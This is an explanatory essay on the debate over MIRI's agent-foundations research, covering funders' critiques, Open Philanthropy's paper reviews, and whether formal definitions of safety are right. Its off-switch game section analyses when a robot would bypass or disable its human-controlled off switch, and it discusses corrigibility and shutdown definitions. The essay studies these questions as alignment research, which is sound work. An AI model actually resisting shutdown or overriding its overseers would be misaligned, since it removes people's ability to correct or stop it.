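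Yudkowsky replied that the next theoretical problem on his list was a decision theory for an agent that can modify the part of itself that does the modifying. Multifoliaterose thought this sounded like general AI research. Another commenter proposed first working out what information defines a decision problem, then learning to extract that information from particular agents such as humans, and finally building an algorithm good enough to solve the human version. Multifoliaterose granted that this could work if every step was feasible in time, but pointed out that nobody had broken down the later steps. Multifoliaterose also argued that a subject should not come first just because it could conceivably lead to safe AI, since research in solid-state physics might also make AI safer if cheap new technology calmed politics and calmer governments took more care.

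A third reader proposed a list of steps, starting with using neuroscience to discover human values, and called it a programme full of concrete tasks. Others immediately questioned whether neuroscience could answer that sort of question. A numbered list of steps doesn't break a problem into concrete tasks if the first step is as vague as the whole problem.

One of the institute's visiting fellows then revealed that a group there had lists of hundreds of problems and was turning them into a roadmap. The group preferred to work quietly until it knew who its audience was and what security precautions made sense. When a reader protested, the fellow explained that nobody yet knew which problems needed solving or whether the group had phrased them correctly. Multifoliaterose found this encouraging, because the complaint had been about researching Friendly AI without a breakdown of the problem, and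 the group was looking for one. That seems fair, though donors can't tell how the search is going while the list is private.

One reply compared Friendly AI with nuclear weapons. The commenter wrote that in 1939 nobody knew whether an atom could be split, and six years later atomic bombs had killed hundreds of thousands of people. Multifoliaterose looked up the history, found that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and decided to put less weight on expert pessimism. Another commenter pointed out that nobody in 1939 knew how to teleport or travel back in time either, and people still can't do either.

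The comparison's date is also slightly wrong, and correcting it supports multifoliaterose's argument. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium by the end of 1938. The obvious next question was whether each split releases enough neutrons to cause further splits, and by the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York had found that it releases more than one on average. The bomb was years away, but physicists already had specific tasks. Friendly AI in 2010 looked more like Leo Szilard's position in 1933, when he had thought of a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. Ignoring Szilard would have been a mistake, but funding everybody with an idea at that stage would have wasted most of the money.

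Other critics wanted theorems. In a LessWrong exchange after the institute became MIRI, a sceptic doubted that anyone had proved a theorem about Friendly or unfriendly AI, and asked how good the axioms and definitions would be if someone had. A defender conceded that the field was very young and that definitions can miss what people care about, but mentioned recent theorems that might turn out to be relevant. The defender also argued that if MIRI was right about the danger, the shortage of results was a reason to spend more. This is a reasonable argument for starting a field, but it isn't enough to sustain one indefinitely, because it would justify the same spending however little the research produced.

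### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had been asking the institute's supporters similar questions. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, hoped for tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn granted that the value of such tools was hard to assess because nobody knew when they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

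In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He asked readers to suppose that it had built an extremely powerful AI, had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The formal definition of safety might be wrong, as definitions of security in cryptography have often been, or the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that showed up only after the AI had started changing things. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would depend entirely on an untested theory.

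Karnofsky also accused the institute of ignoring a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best plan and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it, whereas an agent carries out the plan itself. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this too vague to count as a reply. He expected even very capable AI to work as a tool by default. That expectation has not held up well, since companies have built AI agents on purpose. He also worried more broadly that events would make the institute's concepts irrelevant, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anybody had a computer.

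Much of the rest of Karnofsky's critique concerned things a donor could check. He thought an organisation making such important claims should have won more impressive endorsements if it was arguing them well. He could find no public endorsement of the institute's specific views from its famous supporters Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, who might have been backing it for other reasons. The institute also published little for the size of its staff. He wanted it to expose itself to feedback, for example by producing innovations that outsiders would recognise as valuable. He rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that the institute's leading figures did too.

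More research could answer some of these complaints, but not Karnofsky's estimate of 90 per cent, because he had already assumed an argument that 100 experts accepted. To change his mind about the estimate, the institute would have had to show that people can get a definition right without trying it out.

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and replied that some complaints were correct, especially those about how well the institute had been run in the past, and that the rest were mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) argued that a Friendly AI team wouldn't blindly develop one approach, since part of its job would be to learn which kinds of research were likely to stay useful given future developments. In the discussion underneath, Yudkowsky wrote that people should probably fund a sister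 organisation that taught rationality if his writings hadn't convinced them that he could identify good mathematical problems. That amounted to asking donors to trust his judgement, since in 2012 they had very little published mathematics to evaluate. Karnofsky replied that an organisation with a broader mission ought to be more impressive overall, and that one that only wanted to analyse how to design a safe utility function could meet a lower standard.

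### Publishing the problems

In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, Muehlhauser (2012) reported that people who came to care about the subject usually asked first what the technical research agenda was. He admitted that the institute had not yet explained much of it. He proposed a document stating the open problems as precisely as possible, which would take $40,000 and a few months of staff time. His examples included a version of Solomonoff induction for a reasoner that is itself part of the world, and a way to derive utility functions from realistic models of how people decide. But he thought much of the agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons one might keep quiet about the DNA of a synthetic supervirus.

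Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting in which Karnofsky and two scientists questioned Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about their plans. By then MIRI had turned to mathematics. It was holding research workshops, and Paul Christiano was writing a journal paper on a result in probability and mathematical logic that had come out of one of them. Yudkowsky's next job was to describe a batch of open problems as fast as he could, perhaps on Facebook. Muehlhauser said MIRI was doing technical work because nobody else was going to do it, it attracted very able people, and academics were more interested in it than in essays on strategy.

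Once MIRI had tasks, the debate turned to whether they were the right ones. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, didn't think AI researchers generally considered self-reference an important problem, and wasn't sure mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked why designers should worry about safety at the level of a single component, such as a vision system. Yudkowsky said he would happily put an ordinary learned vision system in a Friendly AI, but was much more nervous about learned components that decide how the AI rewrites itself. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them to hold exactly as stated, but that 10,000 successes in simulation don't guarantee success on the first real-world attempt, because the conditions have changed.

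### The review of five papers

Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 carried out the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's mathematics. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. Four results were about giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about a proof assistant that can reason about its own proofs.

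Four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) split up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda as a whole.

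*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which the foundation described its questions. It asked outside reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. It did not ask them about AI risk, and left its own advisers to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would make AI safer.

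The overall verdict was that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

The reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) vary in their judgments. The outside reviewer of the proof-assistant paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. One adviser thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected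 AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

A paper on making predictions when the answers arrive late got much worse reviews. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument, and found gaps in the published proof that seemed fixable with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

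The remaining public reviews concern inductive coherence, an earlier standard for probabilities of mathematical statements. A reviewer pointed out that someone who had to act soon wouldn't know how far the current probabilities were from their final values. An adviser added that a program could meet the standard while assigning certainty to a statement it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct the error with more computing time, and that a weaker reasoner that represented its own uncertainty accurately might be safer. The adviser's example of better research was double Q-learning, a method that corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards and that had already improved working systems.

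In predictions he sent the foundation beforehand, Soares foresaw the general lack of enthusiasm but not which of MIRI's papers outsiders would value. He gave the paper on late answers an 8 per cent chance of a good outside review and the one on inductive coherence 20 per cent. He gave the proof-assistant paper only 10 per cent, and it got the best review of all.

Soares also argued that reviewing the papers one at a time missed the point of two of them. Inductive coherence respects the logical relations between statements, and the method for late answers learns from patterns in past results. He agreed that neither method was compelling alone, but said they interested MIRI because their simple versions didn't fit together. The attempt to combine them had led to logical induction.

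In a note written before the reviews, Yudkowsky objected to judging the work by its difficulty. He expected any technique that people could use in a safe AI to have a simple core that would make a reviewer think "Oh I could have thought of that". He thought a hard proof was more likely to mean that the researchers were still confused. He has a point, since Goldwasser and Micali's guessing game takes only four lines to state. But trivial ideas are simple too, and often the only way to tell the difference is to wait and see what other people build with them.

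On relevance, the advisers agreed most strongly that this research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since developed through deep learning.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It thought someone could argue for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date, but most of the foundation's reasons had little to do with the theorems. The foundation wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early. It also distrusted its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The foundation expected that renewing the grant two years later would require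 a stronger, more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### Dewey's 20 per cent and 10 per cent

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, its attempt to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from principles. The most convincing case he could construct for it was that developers who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic, and that beyond some point nobody will be able to correct them.

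Soares called this a decent summary but changed one step. He expected most serious flaws to produce an AI that didn't work or was obviously unsafe. He worried more about choices that look small at the time and cause trouble for decades. For instance, the designers of the programming language C decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that run past the end are still a major source of security holes.

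Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they had done relatively little other alignment research. One reason was that he doubted the theory would apply to real AI systems. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete description of an ideal reasoner to predict, explain or fix a fault in such a system. If the theory applied to advanced AI, some early version of it should apply to current AI, at least if the two were similar. Engineers would also have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. His other reason was that the work had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising.

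When Dewey took other research into account, the figure fell from 20 to about 10 per cent, which implies that he expected other methods to be enough in about half the cases where the theory would have helped. He saw more promise in training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come out of a series of steps that people had endorsed. The AI wouldn't need to imitate human judgement perfectly, because, as Christiano had argued, even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. An AI that was roughly right about human wishes would ask before acting, and could then correct its other errors. If a lack of theory was dangerous, Dewey expected some early failures to reveal it, though he accepted that certain failures might appear only in very capable systems.

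Soares didn't think AIXI was a fair precedent. He suggested that it had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents, and he expected a theory of uncertainty about mathematics to help AI designers the way probability theory already does.

Dewey described his figures as rough and thought parts of his analysis were very likely to be wrong. He wanted somebody to do the work even at a 10 per cent chance, since few other funders or researchers would. He thought MIRI was about the right size for it.

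Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine-learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical, on balance, after hearing from its advisers, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

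The foundation gave MIRI another $7.7 million over two years in 2020, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its annual support had risen nearly eightfold in four years. That December, MIRI announced that its main research programme had largely failed. Funders can choose to back work that is unlikely to succeed, so grants are a bad measure of how much theory exists.

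### When does it matter that experts aren't interested?

Dewey counted AI researchers' lack of interest as evidence against MIRI's work on ideal agents, but he discounted philosophers' lack of interest in its decision theory. He was fairly sure that the decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, based mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously, and partly on the absence of good objections. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't make the same allowance for the work on ideal agents because he had no similar group of experts who admired it.

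Dewey had some evidence that communication wasn't the main problem. The reviewers had mostly described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, which would be surprising if MIRI's style had put them off before they understood the work. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed. Researchers at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, were publishing on corrigibility and how to specify values, and Stuart Russell, who led it, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. MIRI had proposed these topics as an outsider too, and in the same odd style, so that oddness can't fully explain the difference in reception.

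MIRI's position outside the universities probably explains some of the lack of academic interest in its work. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. The best-reviewed paper had a co-author who was a major contributor to the proof assistant it used, and it appeared at an established conference on theorem proving. MIRI also picked problems partly because other researchers were unlikely to work on them, so little outside work on them would be expected whether or not they were important.

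An unimpressed review is weak evidence against a piece of work if valuable work would often get one too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 80 per cent of reviewers would be unimpressed by valuable work this unfamiliar, and 95 per cent by worthless work. One unimpressed review would then lower the odds that the work is valuable only slightly, multiplying them by 80/95, or about 0.84. One enthusiastic review would multiply them by 20/5, or 4. Open Philanthropy could therefore reasonably give more weight to one outstanding researcher's enthusiasm than to several unimpressed reviews. But a funder who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiastic reviewer, even for worthless work. On the same figures, if 14 people independently read a worthless paper, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one will be enthusiastic.

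Experts could not respond to the problems that the institute kept to itself in 2012, or to the research that MIRI withheld under a policy it adopted in 2018. Their silence therefore did not show that they were indifferent to this work or that it was bad. The secrecy also left donors with no outside evidence that the work was good.

### Four kinds of evidence

Between them, the critics asked for four things, and a research programme can have some of them without the others.

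| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete subproblems | People can start work | Whether these are the right problems |
| Published results | Outsiders can check the proofs | Whether the results matter |
| Expert endorsement | A qualified reader sees value in the work | Whether other qualified readers would agree |
| Use on present systems | The assumptions hold well enough somewhere | Whether they will hold for more capable systems |

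Use on present systems is the hardest of these four criteria to fake, but also the hardest for advocates of early theory to meet, because they want the theory ready before the machines it describes exist. Logical induction had met the other three by the end of 2017. It answered a definite question, MIRI had published the proofs, and a leading researcher admired it, but its algorithm was far too slow for practical use.

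Work can also have all four and still be built on the wrong central definition. An outside reviewer of the paper on inductive coherence thought it was clearly written and its theorems seemed correct, but could not see why the properties of inductive coherence were the "right" ones to demand of a reasoner's probabilities.

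## How can one tell whether a definition captures the right thing?

The reviewer of the paper on inductive coherence asked a question that no proof can answer. A proof starts from its definitions, so if a definition of "safe" leaves something out, the conclusion will too, even if every step is correct. Mathematicians can prove that a definition has some further consequence, for instance that any machine meeting it also lets people switch it off. Somebody still has to judge whether that is what people wanted, because their idea of safety is informal and a theorem can only relate formal statements to each other.

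This makes the second of the four tests the hardest. Deciding whether a definition is right takes judgement, and a whole field can get it wrong for years. For the other three, a proof assistant can check validity, engineers can measure whether some assumptions hold, and anyone can look up who has built on a result.

A more formal definition has the same problem. Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation announced in 2023, wants to give AI a goal "fully made of math", with no human words whose meaning is left open. This would remove ambiguity from the goal, but Orthogonal still relies on the human word "desirable" to say what makes a goal good. Its condition is that a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given the goal.

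### The off-switch game

A small theorem about a robot with an off switch shows how the difficulty arises in practice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) returned to the problem that Soares and colleagues had called wide open, but changed the robot's goal to achieving whatever the human wants, with the robot unsure what that is.

The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20.

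| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human stops the action only when it is bad. The general proof is just as short. If U is the action's value, a perfect human always secures the larger of U and 0, and

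E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is what the robot gets by deferring, and the right side is the best it can do alone. So it never gains by disabling the switch, and if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to keep the switch working.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

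0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This falls below 0 once e exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and the robot switches itself off instead. A more confident robot stops deferring at a lower error rate. If it is 99 per cent sure the action is good, acting at once yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will bypass a human who is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time.

Sometimes that is the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they calculated the robot's incentive to defer as

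σ²s − |μ|c,

where s is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty therefore favours deferring only if the human's choices depend on what the action is worth. If the human presses the switch at random, s is zero and the robot has no reason to wait.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more makes it less useful, and this loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

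### Which tests does the theorem pass?

The proof is valid, and a reader can check the main result in a few lines.

The assumptions are much further from real systems. The robot must already have the goal of doing what the human wants, and nobody knows how to give a machine that goal reliably. The human's choice must also be the robot's only source of information about what the human wants, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation. If the human errs one time in ten, the robot in the example gets 4.6 by deferring, but it would get 6 if it could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good, and then decide.

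Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and the particular pattern of human error typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of error. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what the human wants. The robot still never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but the theorem doesn't show that uncertainty is enough. The game therefore passes the test of later use, though on a small scale.

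Whether the off-switch game has the right definition depends on what people want from an off switch. The game captures well a robot that treats a sensible person's objection as evidence. But people also want the switch for occasions when the robot's beliefs are wrong. A robot that is mistakenly certain its action is good expects to gain nothing by deferring, so it has no incentive to protect the switch when people need it most. Ryan Carey made this objection in 2017, with examples in which a programmer's error removes the robot's reason to obey. The theorem is about a robot that makes good use of advice, and is easily misread as showing that people can always stop the robot.

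### Definitions under pressure

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks a definition should hold up when somebody tries hard to exploit it. *Why Agent Foundations?* retells the story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight, it made nails that were more like lumps of steel. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Wentworth expects a powerful AI to exploit any approximate definition of "good" in the same way.

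His example of a definition that survives concerns a device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers could require the leaked signal to have zero correlation with the internal signal. But suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero because −1 and 1 produce the same leak and cancel out, yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal was 0.

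Mutual information measures how much one signal reveals about another in any way. Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the internal signal. If the designers require it to be zero, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the internal signal from the leak, however they analyze it. Shannon's perfect secrecy is the same condition applied to encrypted messages. Wentworth calls a definition this robust the "True Name" of a thing.

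He accepts that people can manage without one. Competition and reputation led sellers to supply good nails long before economists had a theory of either. But people also got markets and ciphers wrong many times, and he doubts that they would discover a similar mistake about AI in time to correct it.

One reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that every real device leaks a little. A thick lead wall only makes the leak small, and an engineer who writes "zero" means zero within some tolerance. A definition that doesn't cover near misses may therefore help little in building something. Cryptographers dealt with this by allowing the attacker a negligible edge in the definition of secure encryption. Another reader complained that "robust to optimisation" describes good definitions without defining them, much as "hard to push" describes inertia without defining it. This complaint is fair,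 but Wentworth also proposes a more concrete check, the "acid test", in which researchers show by proof and by experiment that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

*From Barriers to Alignment*, a recent formal account of corrigibility, ranks an agent's goals strictly to put safety first, so that a lower goal matters only when the agent's options tie on every higher one. A reader pointed out that an agent that is uncertain about the world will almost never find an exact tie. Suppose one plan has a 99.9999 per cent chance of keeping the switch working and does no useful work, while another has a 99.9998 per cent chance and cures a disease. The agent picks the first plan, and it will neglect its lower goals in nearly every other decision too.

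### Cases nobody had in mind

A definition gains credibility when it gives the right answer in a case its inventors never considered. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *15* (2022), Wentworth describes testing the usual definition of a rational agent, as something that maximises expected utility, on financial markets. Work on corrigibility and the off-switch game relies on this definition. According to coherence theorems, a system must be maximising expected utility if nobody can extract money from it through a series of trades. Nobody can do this to an ideal financial market, so Wentworth looked for the market's utility function, but he found that economists had already proved that there generally isn't one.

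A market of two people can lack a single utility function even though nobody can drain money from it. Suppose Ann and Ben will swap one arrangement for another only if neither of them loses. Arrangement X is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, Y is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and Z is worth 4 to Ann and 2 to Ben. They will move from X to Z, but not between X and Y in either direction. If the pair had a single utility function, X and Y would have to score the same. Z scores higher than X, so it would also score higher than Y, and they should be willing to move from Y to Z, but they refuse because Ben would lose. Nobody can drain money from them because they never accept a trade that makes either of them worse off.

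The coherence theorems are still valid, but they assume the agent can rank any two options, and Ann and Ben as a pair cannot. The example suggests that the definition is too narrow, and that a company, a government or a machine with several competing parts might behave sensibly without meeting it.

Logical induction did better on a similar test. Its criterion doesn't mention self-trust, but Garrabrant and colleagues derived self-trust from it. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something about reasoning, though not that it captures safety, which it wasn't designed to do.

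### Definitions that turn out to agree

The definition of computability has the best evidence of any in this subject, because Church and Turing started from different ideas and arrived at the same functions. That match would be very unlikely if each had made up a definition that suited him. Agreement is weaker evidence when people learned from each other or overlook the same thing. For example, two programmers who both forget that a sorting program must keep the customer's data will write equivalent but wrong specifications.

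Research on shutdown has not reached this kind of agreement. The agent that Soares and colleagues designed shuts down no matter who presses the switch, even if it is the toddler in the driverless car. The robot in the off-switch game would have disabled the switch before setting off. If an experienced engineer wants to stop a factory robot that is certain she is mistaken, the agent from Soares and colleagues again obeys, and the off-switch robot does not. Many people would want the car to ignore the toddler and the factory robot to obey the engineer, but neither definition leads to both outcomes.

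### How general should a definition be?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, looks for definitions that cover as many kinds of mind as possible. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she describes an agent to Petillo as anything that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to turn this description, which covers people and any aliens that may exist, into an exact definition.

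She gives several reasons for working at this level. Today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to dangerous AI. A definition of "aligned" shouldn't depend on the details of one algorithm. And if an AI is to learn what people value, the theory has to describe the people as well as the AI. She also argues that nobody can reliably extrapolate an experimental trend without a theory, because the system's behaviour may change abruptly just beyond the last measurement.

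A general definition can still rest on bad assumptions. Before anyone builds a powerful AI from her theory, Kosoy wants to reduce its assumptions to a simple and intuitive core, work out their consequences in detail, and connect them to what physicists, biologists and cognitive scientists know. She also wants to study scaled-down versions of the AI. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, she proposes designing these experiments to do as little harm as possible if the theory is wrong, and returning to the theory whenever one reveals a problem. Her plan can therefore tolerate a wrong definition at first, as long as the small experiments reveal the mistake.

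Some people doubt that such a theory is possible. Kosoy answers that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else. This is a reason to try, but it doesn't make success more likely. One reader thought her confidence in mathematics was only an intuition, and noted that machine learning and psychology both use mathematics without relying on rigorous proofs about their central problems.

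### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence has a simple definition. He wrote that momentum has an exact theory, in which it is mass multiplied by velocity and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because that would require describing the whole animal and its environment. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality", and said that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to his doubts about this view.

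His main evidence was that human brains, animal brains and neural networks are all messy. Describing people as having beliefs and goals works well in everyday life, but he doubted that it would work for a mind far more capable than ours. The description might still be a good approximation except in extreme cases, as Newton's physics is to Einstein's, or using it might be like a caveman applying his intuitions about thrown rocks to outer space.

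Kosoy replied that biologists have a perfectly good definition of fitness, as an organism's expected number of descendants, and a useful mathematical theory of it. For example, suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two types of bacteria, and in each generation a bacterium of the first type leaves three descendants and one of the second type leaves two. After ten generations the first type outnumbers the second by (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Ngo answered that one could define intelligence in the same way, as expected performance on a wide range of tasks, but that this would give a way to measure intelligence without explaining how it works. Similarly, the theory of fitness predicts how the bacteria population changes given the numbers three and two, but doesn't explain why one type leaves more descendants.

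Kosoy also argued that a theory of all possible minds can be simple even if every actual mind is complicated. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but geologists can have a fairly simple theory of the shapes continents can take. A critic responded that better algorithms tend to be more complicated, such as the fast methods for multiplying matrices. Kosoy thought mathematicians could probably find a simple account of what is possible even there.

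Abram Demski, who worked on the theorems about self-trust, thought Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. He considered rationality closer to fitness than to momentum but still wanted a theory of it. Biologists needed the theory of evolution even though fitness is messy, and they have since used it to build others, such as the theory explaining why animals help their relatives.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had a more practical worry, which *Something like realism about rationality* sets out in three premises: it is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it, real AI systems are that far above theories of ideal rationality, and those theories will always be imprecise. Software shows why precision matters. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can ignore the circuits that do the addition, because the answer is practically always right.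 But if each of ten independent layers were right only 90 per cent of the time, all ten would be right only about 35 per cent of the time.

Demski's answer came from computer security, where engineers want an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and don't need an accurate model of every attacker. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020) treated how precise a theory of rationality can be as central to the debate about highly reliable agent design. It counted a theory as precise if people could build several levels on it. David Manheim disagreed with this criterion because he thought that more levels made things worse.

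Ngo's comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't settle the matter, because people can build on the concepts of both momentum and fitness. A theory of intelligence that resembled the theory of evolution might explain a lot without being enough to certify a particular machine. Ngo hasn't dismissed the field either. He later reviewed his donations in *ricraz's Shortform* (ricraz is his username) and had fewer doubts about agent foundations conferences than about conferences in general.

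### Are informal assumptions more realistic?

Shah also doubted that formal assumptions are better than informal ones. Proving a theorem requires stating every assumption mathematically, such as a limit on how fast a function can change. An informal argument can use a vaguer assumption that Shah thought more likely to be true, such as that it is safe to let a person think about a question for a day. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he is less confident than MIRI that people can prove AI systems safe, and more confident that researchers can fix problems as they arise.

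He gave the example of an engineer who assumes that the forces on a bridge will never exceed some limit, and proves that the bridge will stand. The bridge then falls because of resonance, in which small pushes in time with its swaying make it sway more and more. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a proof that starts from those equations covers it even if the engineer has never heard of it. This is a good reply if the engineer models a bridge that moves. A proof that treats the bridge as motionless under a steady load leaves resonance out, and the engineer would not discover the omission by checking the proof.

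Kosoy thought that mathematics could express Shah's informal assumption too. One can treat a day of human thought as a function from questions to answers. Suppose there is a proof that a certain kind of network can learn every function in some class. If the human function is safe and belongs to that class, a network that learns to imitate it well enough is also safe. Shah expected to find an assumption like "belongs to that class" implausible in any realistic case.

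Waiting for a perfect method is also risky, which Shah illustrated with a bet on whether 21 coin tosses will produce more heads or more tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each toss with a probability of 1 per cent. Another is perfect but has only an even chance of being finished in time. If the errors are independent, a person using the first machine would be right about 97 per cent of the time. A person relying on the second would be right 75 per cent of the time, guessing blindly if it wasn't ready. Shah said that the example wasn't a proper model of alignment, and Wentworth's argument about optimisation gives one reason. An AI searching for weaknesses would find and exploit the cases where the method fails, so the errors would not be random and independent.

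Shah said he would change his mind if he saw a mathematical definition of safety that didn't just move the difficulty somewhere else, or a program that could label any AI system safe or unsafe and whose answers he would trust. He was willing to give the program unlimited computing power, so he was asking for an unbounded solution to the problem of recognising safety.

Public funders have begun to ask for both theory and scrutiny of its assumptions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, wants researchers to develop mathematical models of how training shapes a network and to critically examine the models' assumptions.

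### The charge of mathiness

In 2015 the economist Paul Romer popularised the word "mathiness" for papers that mix words and symbols so loosely that their verbal conclusions don't follow from the mathematics. In 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt (one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers) complained of the same habit in machine learning, so it isn't peculiar to AI safety.

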